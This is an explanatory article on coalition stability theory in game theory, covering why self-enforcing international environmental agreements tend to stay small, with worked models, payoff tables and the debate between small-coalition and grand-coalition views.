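# Coalition Stability Theory and Why Self-Enforcing Agreements Stay Small

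## What makes an agreement self-enforcing

Coalition stability theory is the branch of game theory that studies which groups hold together when no outsider can force them to. Economists use it mostly to study treaties between states, especially environmental ones, and have also applied its models to price cartels, joint research and monetary policy. Its central concept is the self-enforcing agreement, which lasts because each party does better by staying in than by leaving.

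Treaties have to be self-enforcing because states are sovereign. No authority can hold a government to a treaty the way courts and police can hold a firm to a contract. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) treats this as the essential feature of environmental treaties and concludes that they achieve little when many countries share the resource in question.

Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol shows that even a rigorous compliance system can do little to bind a country that chooses to leave. The protocol, which dates from 1997, set emission targets for industrial countries. *An Introduction to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Mechanism*, by the secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), ranks its compliance system among the most comprehensive and rigorous of any environmental treaty. By 2011 Canada's annual emissions were about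 a third above their 1990 level. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that meeting the target would cost 13.6 billion dollars, as the BBC reported in *Canada to withdraw from Kyoto Protocol* (2011). He also complained that the protocol did not cover the United States or China. Article 27 allows a party to leave one year after giving written notice. Canada gave notice on 15 December 2011 and left on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the protocol's first commitment period ended. A later secretariat note, *Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol* (2014), found that Canada had no duties for the second period and that its remaining duties for the first were "less clear".

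The United States has left the Paris Agreement of 2015 twice. It left under the first Trump administration, rejoined on 19 February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026, according to Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program. It has since given notice that it will also leave the underlying climate convention on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations notice *United States of America* (2026). Both exits from the Paris Agreement happened under a different party from the one that had joined, so they show that a government can leave if it wants to, but are weak evidence that states weigh national gains and losses the way a model assumes.

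### Public goods and free riding

Each tonne of carbon dioxide that a country cuts slows warming for every country, including those that cut nothing. Economists call such a benefit a public good, meaning that once it exists, nobody can keep it from those who did not contribute. A country free-rides when it benefits from other countries' cuts and makes none itself.

Suppose ten identical countries can each cut emissions by one unit at a cost of $3.5 billion, and each unit cut anywhere saves every country $1 billion in climate damage. The cost ratio, written *c*, is the cost to a country of cutting one unit divided by the benefit that country gets from it, which here is 3.5. A country that cuts alone pays $3.5 billion to gain $1 billion, so it does not cut, even though its cut would bring the ten countries $10 billion in total. If all ten cut, each receives $10 billion, pays $3.5 billion and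 comes out $6.5 billion ahead. But a country would do better still by stopping while the other nine continue, because it would then receive $9 billion and pay nothing.

Mancur Olson gave the classic general account of this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that members of a large group will not act to bring about an outcome that would benefit them all unless someone coerces them or they receive a separate benefit that goes only to those who contribute. This holds even if every member is rational and the whole group agrees on the goal and the means, contrary to the long-held assumption that a shared interest is enough. The reason is largely that each member gets only a fraction of what its own effort brings the group. That fraction is a tenth in a group of ten identical members, as with the countries in the example above, and a millionth in a group of a million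 (Olson 2008, *collective action*). Olson thought small groups could manage some voluntary effort, though usually less than would be best for them, with the members who have most at stake contributing more than their share.

The treaty models descend from Olson's argument, but he asked whether a group's members would contribute, while the models predict how many countries will sign an agreement. "Small" therefore means something different in the two cases. Olson's small group has few beneficiaries, whereas a small coalition in the treaty models may be three countries out of two hundred, even though all two hundred benefit.

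### The participation game

The usual model is a two-stage participation game, which *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) sets out in a general form. There are *N* identical countries. In the first stage, each country decides independently whether to join an agreement, and *n* of them join. In the second stage, the coalition chooses its members' effort to maximise their joint payoff, while each of the *N* − *n* outsiders chooses its effort to maximise its own payoff. When deciding whether to join, each country foresees the second-stage outcome for every possible *n* and takes it into account.

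A country's payoff is $B(Q) - C(q)$, where $Q$ is the total of all countries' cuts, $q$ is its own cut, $B$ is the benefit it draws from the total and $C$ is what its own cut costs. An outsider goes on cutting until one more unit would cost it as much as that unit brings it:

$$B'(Q) = C'(q).$$

The coalition counts the benefit to all *n* members, so each of them goes on until

$$n\,B'(Q) = C'(q).$$

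That factor *n* is the only difference between being a member and being an outsider. Members cut more than outsiders do, and in the simplest case, where each unit of cuts always brings the same benefit, they cut more as their number grows. In some versions of the game, the members move first and the outsiders respond. Karp and Simon note that the order of moves makes no difference in the simplest case, because an outsider's best choice there doesn't depend on what anyone else does.

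The model leaves out cheating, fines and trade penalties. A member either does what the coalition decides or leaves openly, as Canada did. Because the countries are identical, solving the game shows how many will join but not which ones.

The outcome of any agreement lies between two benchmarks: all *N* countries acting alone, each following the outsider's rule, and all *N* maximising their joint payoff, which is the members' rule with *n* equal to *N*. The gain from cooperation is total welfare in the second case minus total welfare in the first. With the ten countries above, acting alone means no cuts and a total of zero, while acting together gives each country 6.5 billion dollars, so the gain from cooperation is 65 billion. Where the first units of abatement are cheap enough, each country makes some cuts in its own interest even when acting alone, and the gain from cooperation includes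 only the welfare added beyond that.

### Internal and external stability

The test for which values of *n* will last comes from the study of cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry in which some firms form a cartel and set the price, while the remaining firms take that price as given and sell as much as is profitable. The cartel's members hold back output to keep the price up. The outsiders get the same price without holding back, so they always earn more. The economist George Stigler had noticed the same thing about mergers, remarking that a merger's promoter gets from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

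The argument that no cartel should survive ignores the effect of a firm's departure on the price. With one fewer member restricting output, the price falls for every firm, including the one that left. Leaving is profitable only if the extra sales make up for the lower price. D'Aspremont and colleagues therefore defined a stable cartel as one that meets two conditions. It is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining.

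They gave an example with simple demand and cost curves in which the only stable cartel has three members, no matter how many more firms are in the industry. For an industry of ten firms, their formulas imply the profits below, in thousandths of the model's unit of money. Without a cartel, each firm would earn 125.

| Firms in the cartel | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
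| 2 | 126.3 | 127.5 |
| 3 | 127.9 | 130.8 |
| 4 | 130.2 | 135.6 |
| 9 | 156.7 | 196.5 |
| 10 | 166.7 | – |

In a cartel of three, each member earns 127.9. A member that left would earn 127.5 as an outsider facing a cartel of two, so it stays. An outsider facing the cartel of three earns 130.8 and would earn only 130.2 as a fourth member, so it stays out. In the full cartel, every firm would earn 166.7, far more than any firm earns when three collude, but the full cartel cannot last because any one firm could earn 196.5 by leaving.

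D'Aspremont and colleagues also proved that a stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite. To find one, start with a single firm and add others for as long as the next one gains by joining. The process must end, at the latest when every firm has joined. With a continuum of infinitely small firms, no stable cartel exists, because a single exit no longer moves the price. In this theory, a group holds together because a member's departure harms that member.

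Treaty models keep both conditions and put national payoffs in place of profits. Write $M(n)$ for what a member gets when there are *n* members, and $O(n)$ for what an outsider gets. Internal stability is then $M(n) \ge O(n-1)$, and external stability is $O(n) > M(n+1)$. Both comparisons have the same form, so one function is enough for the two of them. Karp and Simon call it the joiner's gain:

$$g(n) = M(n) - O(n-1).$$

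This is what a country gets as the *n*-th member, minus what it would get outside an agreement of *n* − 1 members. An agreement of *n* countries is stable when

$$g(n) \ge 0 > g(n+1).$$

The *n*-th member is no worse off for having joined, but an (*n*+1)-th would be worse off. The first condition allows indifference and the second doesn't because Karp and Simon assume that an indifferent country joins, whereas in the 1983 paper it stays where it is. When every country is already a member, only the first condition applies. For the cartel in the table, $g(3)$ is about 0.3 and $g(4)$ is about −0.6, so the cartel stops at three members.

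For the simplest case, Karp and Simon split a country's gain from joining into two parts. The newcomer first raises its own cuts from an outsider's level to the existing members' level. This lowers its payoff, because the outsider's level was the best for it acting alone. The coalition, which now counts one more country's benefit, then raises the cuts of all its members, including the newcomer, and the newcomer gains from this second step. It joins if that gain is at least as large as the loss from the first step.

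If nine of the ten countries with a cost ratio of 3.5 have joined, and each has already cut the one unit it can, the tenth would pay 3.5 billion dollars to gain 1 billion, a loss of 2.5 billion. The other nine cannot cut more in response, so nothing offsets that loss and $g(10)$ is −2.5. The agreement among all ten countries therefore fails the test of internal stability, even though it would deliver the entire gain from cooperation and leave each country 6.5 billion dollars better off than with no agreement.

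The test assumes that when one country leaves, all the others stay. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), reviewing the field in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, call players who reason this way myopic. In a rival tradition, players expect any single exit to bring the whole agreement down, so they have much less reason to leave. Agreements are typically small in the first approach and all-inclusive in the second, a difference that Grabisch and colleagues attribute to this choice of assumption.

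The algebra does not depend on the good being clean air. A restraint agreement on frontier AI would be a treaty between states to limit, slow or halt the development of the most capable AI systems. Such a treaty could be unstable because a state that stayed outside might benefit from whatever safety the others' restraint produced while gaining the commercial and military lead they had given up, and no court could order it to stop.

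## The case that effective agreements stay small

In the early 1990s, several economists applied the stability test to treaties over shared resources. They found that a self-enforcing agreement usually has only a few members, and that one with many members changes little. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, called this the "Small Stable Coalitions" thesis and attributed it to papers by Scott Barrett, Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco. Michael Hoel reached much the same conclusion for countries that differ from one another.

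### Three members, however many countries

Suppose that every unit of cuts brings each of *N* identical countries a benefit of one, and that a country cutting *q* units pays $q^2/2$, so that each further unit costs it more than the last. Its payoff is $Q - q^2/2$. By the rules already given for outsiders and members, an outsider cuts one unit and each of *n* members cuts *n* units. Total cuts are then $n^2 + N - n$, and the payoffs are

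$$M(n) = N - n + \tfrac{1}{2}n^2, \qquad O(n) = N - n + n^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The joiner's gain follows by subtraction:

$$g(n) = M(n) - O(n-1) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(n-1)(n-3).$$

The gain from joining does not depend on *N*, the number of countries. It is one half for the second member, zero for the third and −1.5 for the fourth, and it keeps falling as the coalition grows. If an indifferent country joins, the stable coalition has three members, whether the world has five countries or two hundred.

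Karp and Simon explain why effective agreements stay small by dividing joining into two steps. The *n*-th member first raises its own cuts from 1 to *n* − 1, the level of the existing members, and loses $(n-2)^2/2$. Then the whole coalition moves from *n* − 1 to *n*, and the newcomer gains 0.5. The gain is the same at every size, but the loss grows with the square of *n* − 2. The third member loses 0.5 and gains 0.5, while the tenth would lose 32 for the same gain.

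With 100 countries the payoffs are as follows.

| Members | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 99.5 | 9,950 |
| 2 | 100 | 101.5 | 10,147 |
| 3 | 101.5 | 105.5 | 10,538 |
| 4 | 104 | 111.5 | 11,120 |
| 99 | 4,901.5 | 9,801.5 | 495,050 |
| 100 | 5,000 | – | 500,000 |

Each of the 100 countries gets 99.5 when all act alone and 5,000 when all cooperate, so full cooperation raises the world total by 490,050. The three-member coalition raises it by 588, about 0.12% of that gain. A country that left the full agreement would nearly double its payoff, to 9,801.5, because the other 99 would reduce their cuts only from 100 units each to 99.

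Karp and Simon give a formula for the share of the gain that the stable coalition captures:

$$\frac{12(N-2)}{N(N-1)^2}.$$

The stable coalition captures all of the gain from full cooperation when there are three countries in total, 45% when there are five, 12% when there are ten and 0.12% when there are a hundred. These shares do not depend on the slope of the marginal cost curve. A technology that flattens the curve, making all cuts proportionally cheaper, raises welfare but changes neither the size of the coalition nor its share of the gain.

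Barrett (1995) applied the same model to ten countries in *The economics of international agreements*, a study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), and traced the result to the size of the punishment for leaving. When a member leaves, the others cut less because they no longer count the benefits to that country. This threat is credible, since cutting less is then in their own interest. But in a large group, one departure matters little to the rest, so their response is too mild to outweigh what the country saves by leaving.

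Hoel (1992), in *International environment conventions*, dropped the assumption that all countries are alike. In his example, 100 countries have the same costs of cutting emissions, but the harm they suffer from pollution ranges evenly from zero to a maximum. Members all cut by the same percentage, which the median member chooses. If countries signed whenever the treaty left them better off than no treaty at all, 67 would sign, cut their emissions by 45% and secure about two-thirds of the welfare available under the best possible policy. Hoel then applied a stricter test, in which each country compares joining with staying out, assuming the other countries' membership doesn't change. Only two countries join under this test, and they lower their emissions from 99% of the uncontrolled level to 98%. The number is still two in a world of ten million countries. Nearly all the countries that would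 gain from a broad treaty therefore stay out of it, solely because of the incentive to free-ride.

Carraro and Siniscalco, in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (1993), explicitly distinguished profitable agreements from stable ones. An agreement is profitable if its members do better with it than without it, but that doesn't guarantee stability. They found that coalitions meeting both conditions exist but include only a few of the negotiating countries, although money transfers can enlarge them if some countries commit themselves in advance. Carraro (1998), in *The Structure of International Environmental Agreements*, judged an agreement signed by every country quite unlikely, even with transfers and negotiations that cover several issues at once. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, reported small coalitions for a large set of specific payoff functions, so the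 result isn't limited to one function, though it does depend on the shape of the cost curve.

### The small-coalition paradox

In the model with three members, the size of the coalition doesn't depend on how much is at stake. It does in an even simpler model, which Karp and Simon take from a 2003 book by Barrett. Each country can cut at most one unit. Cutting it costs that country *c* and gives every country a benefit of one, so *c* is the cost ratio. The example of ten countries with a cost ratio of 3.5 uses this model.

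A coalition of *n* values each unit at *n*, so its members cut only if *n* is at least *c*. The smallest coalition that acts therefore has ⌈*c*⌉ members (*c* rounded up). If one of them leaves, cutting no longer pays for the others, so they stop and the country that left gets nothing. With one more member, the others would keep cutting after a departure, so each member could leave, save *c* and lose only the one unit of benefit that its own cut brought it. The stable size is thus ⌈*c*⌉. Among the ten countries, four would sign, and the coalition would secure 26 billion dollars of the possible 65 billion.

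For 100 countries, acting alone yields zero and full cooperation yields $100(100 - c)$. The stable coalition secures $(100 - c)\lceil c \rceil$.

| Cost ratio | Stable size | Gain from cooperation | Gain captured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 9,750 | 292.5 | 3% |
| 50.5 | 51 | 4,950 | 2,524.5 | 51% |
| 90.5 | 91 | 950 | 864.5 | 91% |
| 99.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100% |

At a cost ratio of 2.5, a unit of cuts costs 2.5 and brings the world 100, yet only three countries sign. At 90.5, the same unit is barely worth its cost, and 91 sign. This pattern is known as the small-coalition paradox. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1997) argued more generally that the international system is least able to sustain cooperation where it is needed most. In his formula, a higher cost lowers the gain from cooperation, but it also raises the number of countries that must act together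 before acting is worthwhile, which makes each of them indispensable.

The table also qualifies the paradox a little. In absolute terms, the coalition of 91 achieves about three times as much as the coalition of three. The most productive agreements are those that about half the world signs, which capture about half of a fairly large gain. In this model, a coalition of nearly everyone never secures a large gain.

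Members also do badly compared with outsiders. At a cost ratio of 90.5, each of the 91 members gets a payoff of 0.5 and each of the nine outsiders gets 91. Every country would like to be one of the nine, but if too few sign, those outside would rather join than see the agreement fail. This is a game of chicken. Barrett noted that if countries decided one after another, the first would decline and leave the last ⌈*c*⌉ to sign. In the FAO study, he admitted that it was not obvious how countries would arrive at the equilibrium in practice. He thought differences between countries ease the problem because some gain more from joining than others.

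### Benefits that level off

Both models assume that the hundredth unit of cuts is worth as much as the first. In his 1994 paper Barrett used a benefit that levels off as the problem nears solution, together with rising costs. The payoff has the form

$$\frac{\beta}{N}\left(aQ - \tfrac{1}{2}Q^2\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa q^2,$$

where *a* is the total beyond which further cuts bring nothing, β measures how fast the world's marginal benefit falls as cuts accumulate and κ how fast each country's marginal cost rises. The stable size now runs from two countries to all of them, depending on the parameters. Rubio and Ulph (2006), in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited*, pointed out that Barrett obtained this range by numerical simulation, with members moving first, and that he did not stop emissions from going below zero.

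Stable treaties can vary widely in size, but Barrett concluded that when many countries share a resource, a treaty attracts many of them only if its absence would hardly matter. With 100 countries and members moving first, only three sign if κ equals β, even though countries acting alone achieve half of *a* and full cooperation would achieve 99% of it. If κ is a hundredth of β, 51 sign, but countries acting alone already achieve 99% of *a*. For the same *a* and β, the gain from full cooperation is then about 2,500 times smaller, and the 51 members capture only about 2% of it.

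### Repeated dealings and the threat to punish

The models so far leave out repetition. Governments meet year after year, so a country that free-rides this year can suffer for it next year. Suppose 100 countries play the game with cost $q^2/2$ every year and all adopt a strategy called Grim, in which each cooperates until anyone defects and then acts alone forever. A country that stops cooperating while the other 99 carry on gets 9,900.5 that year instead of 5,000, but only 99.5 in every later year. It will keep cooperating if it values a payoff next year at least half as much as the same payoff this year, and this threshold is the same for any number of countries. This is an instance of the folk theorem, the result that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome when they repeat the same game without end.

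Barrett objects that nobody would carry out the threat. Doing so after a breach would leave each of the 100 countries with 99.5 a year forever, when they could immediately agree to restart the treaty and get 5,000 each. Every government knows this in advance, so the threat of permanent collapse deters no one.

Barrett required an agreement to be renegotiation-proof, a concept he took from the economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin. Under such an agreement, no country gains by deviating, and the countries that must punish a deviation do better as a group by punishing than by forgiving. The strategy he used, Getting-Even, is milder than Grim. If a country defects for one year, the others stop cutting emissions for one year while the offender cuts alone, and then everyone resumes cutting.

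Apply it to the game in which each country cuts one unit or none. During the punishment year, each of the punishing countries receives one, the benefit of the offender's single unit. If they forgive at once and go back to full cooperation, each receives *N* − *c*. They will punish only if one is at least as much as *N* − *c*, which gives the limit

$$N \le c + 1.$$

With 100 countries and a cost ratio of 2.5, each country punishing a defector would have to give up 97.5 to collect 1, and it won't. For 100 countries to sustain full cooperation, the cost ratio must be at least 99. The total gain from cooperation is then at most 100, compared with 9,750 at a ratio of 2.5. Barrett gives one example in which even three countries cannot sustain full cooperation and another in which 150 can. He also found that a gentler punishment, in which only some of the others stop cutting, could not hold more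 countries together, because those that kept cutting would prefer to forgive.

For whole-number membership, this limit equals the stable size in the one-off game. The stable size is the number of countries out of 100 predicted to sign, while the limit is the largest number of countries a world can have with all of them cooperating fully. The repeated game leaves open what happens in a larger world.

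In the FAO study Barrett repeated the exercise with benefits that level off and a constant cost per unit. These payoffs support no agreement of any size in the one-off game. Repetition helps, but only up to a point, even when countries care almost as much about the distant future as about the present. At most 67 countries can sustain full cooperation when the unit cost is 0.99, and at most 102 when it is 0.65. Barrett reported the gains from full cooperation over acting alone, divided by $(N-1)^2$, as 0.49 at the higher cost and 0.21 at the lower, or roughly 4,800 and 2,100 for 100 countries. At the higher cost, 100 countries would cut one unit in total if they acted alone and 99 if they all cooperated, but they could not sustain the full agreement. They could sustain it at the lower cost, where they would already cut 35 units acting alone.

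More expensive cuts raise the gain from cooperation here, whereas they lowered it in the game with one unit per country. When cutting is cheap, countries whose benefits level off cut a good deal on their own, so cooperation adds less. In both games, the agreement has fewer members when the gain from cooperation is larger.

The inverse relation between membership and gain in Barrett's figures holds when only the cost changes. If *a* and the unit cost both rise tenfold, the membership limit stays at 67 but the gain grows a hundredfold. A limit of 102 countries can therefore accompany a gain of 21, compared with the 0.49 that went with 67. Membership is limited by the relation between costs and benefits, so a problem can be enormous in dollars and still suit a universal treaty.

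Barrett found the same pattern in a different problem, in which rich countries pay poorer ones to conserve biodiversity. Each donor would rather let the others pay. In the simulations below, the donors' marginal benefit has a slope of 100, and the cost parameter measures how steeply conservation becomes more expensive. The last column assumes 20 donors.

| Cost parameter | Most donors that can sustain full cooperation | Gain from cooperation |
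|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1,823 |
| 1 | 7 | 124 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 71 | 0.02 |

Twenty donors can cooperate fully only in the bottom two rows, where cooperation brings next to nothing.

### Leaving and cheating

Some scholars of international law doubt that punishment matters. Abram and Antonia Chayes observed that treaties seldom provide for sanctions and that governments seldom use the ones that exist, but that states mostly comply because they accept a norm of keeping their word. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance is high because states avoid treaties that demand much of them.

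Barrett's participation game assumes, in line with the Chayeses' premise, that every signatory keeps its promises, and the coalition still stops at ⌈*c*⌉ members. A norm of compliance binds only those who have signed, and no norm obliges a state to sign. The limit on full cooperation is the same in the repeated game, where countries could cheat, so guaranteed compliance adds nothing. (Where cutting becomes cheaper as more countries do it, full cooperation is a little easier to sustain in the participation game than in the repeated one. Barrett attributed this to the participation game's lack of a time dimension, not to guaranteed compliance.) The worst a member can do by cheating is to behave as though it had left, so a punishment strong enough to keep it from leaving will also keep it from cheating. This reasoning assumes that countries can see what the others do, and the model leaves out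 the further problem that a treaty would face if its members could cheat in secret.

Barrett tested the theory against the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Nearly every country belongs to it, and he judged it to be close to full cooperation, so it looks like a counterexample. He argued that the gain from cooperation was small because the benefit to an industrial country of banning the chemicals so far exceeded the cost that it would have wanted the ban even if no other country followed. Cooperation was still needed to win over poorer countries and to keep production from moving to states outside the treaty, and Barrett credited the protocol's trade sanctions with deterring free riders. The explanation fits the theory, but it depends on a judgement about what industrial countries would have done without a treaty, which nobody can observe.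 Barrett conceded the same difficulty in the FAO study when he asked whether the biodiversity convention, which almost every country had signed, achieved nearly everything or nearly nothing.

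## The case that all countries can stay in

Tulkens contrasted the "Small Stable Coalitions" thesis with a "Grand Stable Coalition" thesis, according to which every country can sign the same treaty and gain by keeping to it. Both theses start from the same economic model of cross-border pollution, but they make different assumptions about what the other members do when one country leaves.

In the example of 100 countries with cost $q^2/2$, a country that leaves full cooperation gets 9,801.5 instead of 5,000 if the other 99 keep cooperating, but only 99.5 if they stop.

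### The core solution

The economists Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens based their answer on the core, an older concept in game theory. An outcome is in the core if no country or group of countries could do better by breaking away and making its own arrangement. What a breakaway group can get depends on how the remaining countries respond. In *A core-theoretic solution for the design of cooperative agreements on transfrontier pollution* (1995) and a 1997 article, Chander and Tulkens assumed that they would each act alone. They called the core under this assumption the γ-core.

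No group of countries gains by leaving full cooperation among all 100. If *s* countries leave together and the rest act alone, each of the *s* gets $100 - s + s^2/2$. For any group smaller than 100, this is less than the 5,000 each country gets under full cooperation. It is 99.5 for a single country, 1,300 for a group of 50 and 4,901.5 for a group of 99.

Identical countries can share the gain from cooperation without transfers. If countries differ, some would lose by signing, so Chander and Tulkens added transfers. Each country is reimbursed for the cost of cuts beyond those it would make alone, and pays a share of the total cost of these extra cuts equal to its share of the world's marginal damage. A polluter that suffers no damage breaks even, and the countries that do suffer damage keep the whole gain. Chander and Tulkens acknowledged in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in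 International Environmental Agreements* (2006) that the rule gives those countries a reason to understate their damage.

### Would the others really break up?

After one departure, each of the 99 remaining countries gets 4,901.5 by carrying on and 99.5 by breaking up. The departure reduced each one's payoff by 98.5, and breaking up would reduce it by a further 4,802. Barrett's objection to the threat of permanent collapse applies here too, since the countries that carry out the threat suffer as much as the one they are punishing.

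Chander and Tulkens replied that it would be irrational for the remaining countries to keep cooperating after a departure, because they would be tolerating the waste it causes. They also pointed out that their threat is fairly mild, since the others only go back to what suits each of them individually and don't pollute more to punish the leaver. They conceded, however, that the rest may reasonably accept a departure if the leaver makes few of the cuts and pays little of the bill. This applies to every country in the example, where one exit lowers total cuts from 10,000 to 9,802.

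The argument may not work for important countries either. Suppose the same world had only three countries, each accounting for a third of everything. If one leaves, the other two get 3 each by staying together and 2.5 each by splitting up. As long as every unit of cuts brings the same benefit, the remaining countries gain as a group by continuing to cooperate, however large the one that left.

Breaking up can therefore make sense only as a step towards something better. Chander (2003), in *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation*, assumed that coalitions can merge and split freely and care only about their final payoffs. He concluded that the remaining countries then do best by breaking apart after a departure. In the example, if the break-up lasts one year and all 100 countries then return to full cooperation, each of the 99 loses 4,802 in that year and gains 98.5 in every later one. They need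 49 years to make up the loss, even if they value the distant future as much as the present.

The result that the full coalition will not form can also depend on an assumption about how players react. Eric Maskin argued for this result in 2003 using an axiom that lets a player cut off communication with others. Chander and Tulkens asked whether the axiom already contained the conclusion, and reported that Maskin agreed the full coalition would form without it. The same objection could be made to their own assumption that everyone stops cooperating.

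### Farsighted stability

A third approach is to work out how other countries will react instead of assuming it. Michael Chwe introduced the concept of farsighted stability in 1994. An arrangement is stable in this sense if no group can start a chain of moves that ends in something all its members prefer. Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra built similar foresight into their theory of binding agreements, in which players consider how others will regroup after a split. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2002), in *International Environmental Agreements*, applied the idea to treaties. A country thinking of leaving considers who would leave next and where the departures would stop.

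Stability can be worked out by starting with the smallest agreements. Agreements of two and three are stable and an agreement of four is not, as under the ordinary test. In an agreement of five, a country considering leaving knows that one of the remaining four would then leave too. The first country would end up outside an agreement of three, where it gets 105.5. It gets 107.5 by staying, so an agreement of five is stable.

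An agreement of *n* countries is stable if $M(n) \ge O(n')$, where $n'$ is the next smaller stable size. For the 100 countries, this gives ten stable sizes.

| Stable size | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 99.5 |
| 3 | 101.5 | 101.5 |
| 5 | 107.5 | 105.5 |
| 8 | 124 | 119.5 |
| 12 | 160 | 155.5 |
| 18 | 244 | 231.5 |
| 26 | 412 | 405.5 |
| 38 | 784 | 749.5 |
| 55 | 1,557.5 | 1,505.5 |
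| 79 | 3,141.5 | 3,069.5 |

Full cooperation isn't on the list because a country that left would expect the agreement to shrink to 79 members and would then get 6,261.5, more than the 5,000 it gets by staying. An agreement of 79 still achieves about 75% of the gain from cooperation, compared with 0.12% for an agreement of three.

The stable sizes don't depend on the number of countries in the world. The next size after 79 is 113, so 113 countries could sustain full cooperation, while 112 could sustain an agreement of at most 79. The exact sizes do depend on the assumption that indifferent countries stay. If they left instead, the sizes would be 2, 4, 6, 9, 14, 21, 30, 43, 62, 88. Under either assumption, each size is roughly 1.4 times the one before once the agreements are fairly large.

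Foresight also demands a lot of governments, since a member of the agreement of 79 stays only because it believes that 23 others would follow it out. Agreements of two and three are stable too, so the concept doesn't show which of the ten stable agreements would form. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis found that farsighted agreements can be much larger than some earlier models allowed but are not always efficient.

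Climate change adds a further difficulty because the damage comes from pollution that has built up over time. De Zeeuw (2008), in *Dynamic Effects on the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, compared a game that repeats unchanged with one in which each period's actions alter the conditions of the next. Sufficiently patient countries can sustain large farsighted coalitions in the first game by threatening to stop cooperating, but only small coalitions last in the second.

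### Short treaties as a threat

Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad (2016) showed how carrying out the threat can benefit the countries that make it. In their model, countries invest in green technology as well as cutting emissions, and the members of a treaty choose how long it will bind them. When a treaty is about to expire, countries invest too little because they foresee that their partners will ask more of them in the next round of talks if they can cut emissions more cheaply. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A long treaty avoids it by putting off the next round.

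If many countries join, the members choose a long treaty. If one stays out, the rest prefer a short one, because they don't want to be locked into an agreement with too few members when a better one may be available soon. The country that stayed out then faces a weak, temporary treaty instead of a strong, lasting one. The threat of a short treaty is credible because choosing it is in the other countries' own interest.

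Oddly, the result depends on treaties being incomplete. If a treaty could also dictate investment, there would be no hold-up problem, short treaties would work nearly as well as long ones, and most countries would go back to free-riding. The model also assumes that countries that sign a treaty stay in it for its full term. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, questioned this, citing Canada's exit from Kyoto. They noted that Eugen Kováč and Robert Schmidt had obtained large agreements without such commitment, but only by assuming that a deviation causes a costly delay before countries can reach a long-term agreement.

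### Beliefs about reopened talks

Karp and Sakamoto (2021) model agreements without commitment or deliberate punishment. In each period, any country can reopen talks; otherwise, the current agreement continues. New talks produce either a small agreement or a large one, and all countries share the same belief about the odds. Countries abandon a small agreement at the first opportunity because they hope for a better one. They keep a large one permanently if they are patient enough.

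With 15 countries and the same cost curve as in the example, large agreements become possible once a payoff next period is worth more than about 59% of the same payoff now. Full cooperation requires 86%. With 100 countries, the formula gives 79% for an agreement of ten, 96% for 50 and 98% for all 100. If the talks can reopen every year, 98% means a discount rate of about 2% a year. If they can reopen only every five years, it means about 0.4% a year, and few governments would use a rate that low.

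Full cooperation requires the right beliefs as well as patience. Suppose the 100 countries value a payoff next year at 99% of one today. Full cooperation then lasts only if they think reopened negotiations would have between about a 33% and a 50% chance of restoring it. If the chance were higher, a country could leave, collect 9,801.5 for a year and expect a new full agreement soon afterwards. If it were lower, the other 99 would rather keep their smaller agreement than reopen negotiations, and the country that left could go on free-riding. Karp and Sakamoto call beliefs within this range "sober optimism".

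This answers Barrett's objection, at least formally, because the 99 countries reopen the talks in the expectation of gaining, not to punish anyone. But they would be abandoning an agreement that already gives each of them 98% of what full cooperation would, and risking several years with almost nothing, to gain the last 2%. A risk-averse government would be unlikely to do that.

Barrett would also ask why countries in a small agreement don't move straight to a large one. Karp and Sakamoto reply that these countries can't simply agree to do so, because each outsider would prefer some other outsider to join. They had in mind the climate talks at The Hague in 2000, where countries waited so long for others to give way that there was hardly time left to understand the proposals.

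In the game where each country cuts one unit or none, the small-coalition paradox reverses, and a larger gain from cooperation makes a large agreement easier to sustain. For a large agreement to hold, countries must value a payoff next period at more than $1 - 1/c$ of the same payoff today, where *c* is the cost ratio. That threshold is 60% at a ratio of 2.5, where the gain is large, and about 98% at 50.5. Countries are less tempted to leave when cuts cost less, because leaving saves them less.

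Karp and Sakamoto's results also hold when pollution accumulates, but only if damage rises in proportion to the stock. De Zeeuw's negative finding is based on a different notion of stability, so it doesn't contradict theirs.

### Joining and leaving step by step

Two papers from 2026 follow the formation of an agreement move by move. Grabisch and colleagues let countries join or leave one at a time, each with a probability proportional to what it would gain. The process ends when no country wants to move, although it can cycle indefinitely. They added a cost of leaving, in money or reputation, and found that it can make stable coalitions larger. In the example of 100 countries, a cost of 1.5 is enough to keep an agreement of four countries stable. Full cooperation needs a cost of 4,801.5, almost as much as a country gets from the agreement.

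Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, asks separately whether countries ever reach a full agreement and whether it lasts. In his model, groups can sign agreements that contain earlier agreements, as when two linked carbon markets join a third. He proves that a full agreement, once reached, lasts however impatient the countries are. Ending it would take them back to the arrangement they had before, and a country that preferred that arrangement would not have signed.

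Heitzig's proof depends on a rule that when one party ends an agreement, the agreement ends for everybody. This leaves out the case in which one country withdraws and the others keep cooperating, which is the case that produces small coalitions. His result therefore doesn't settle the dispute over what happens after a country leaves.

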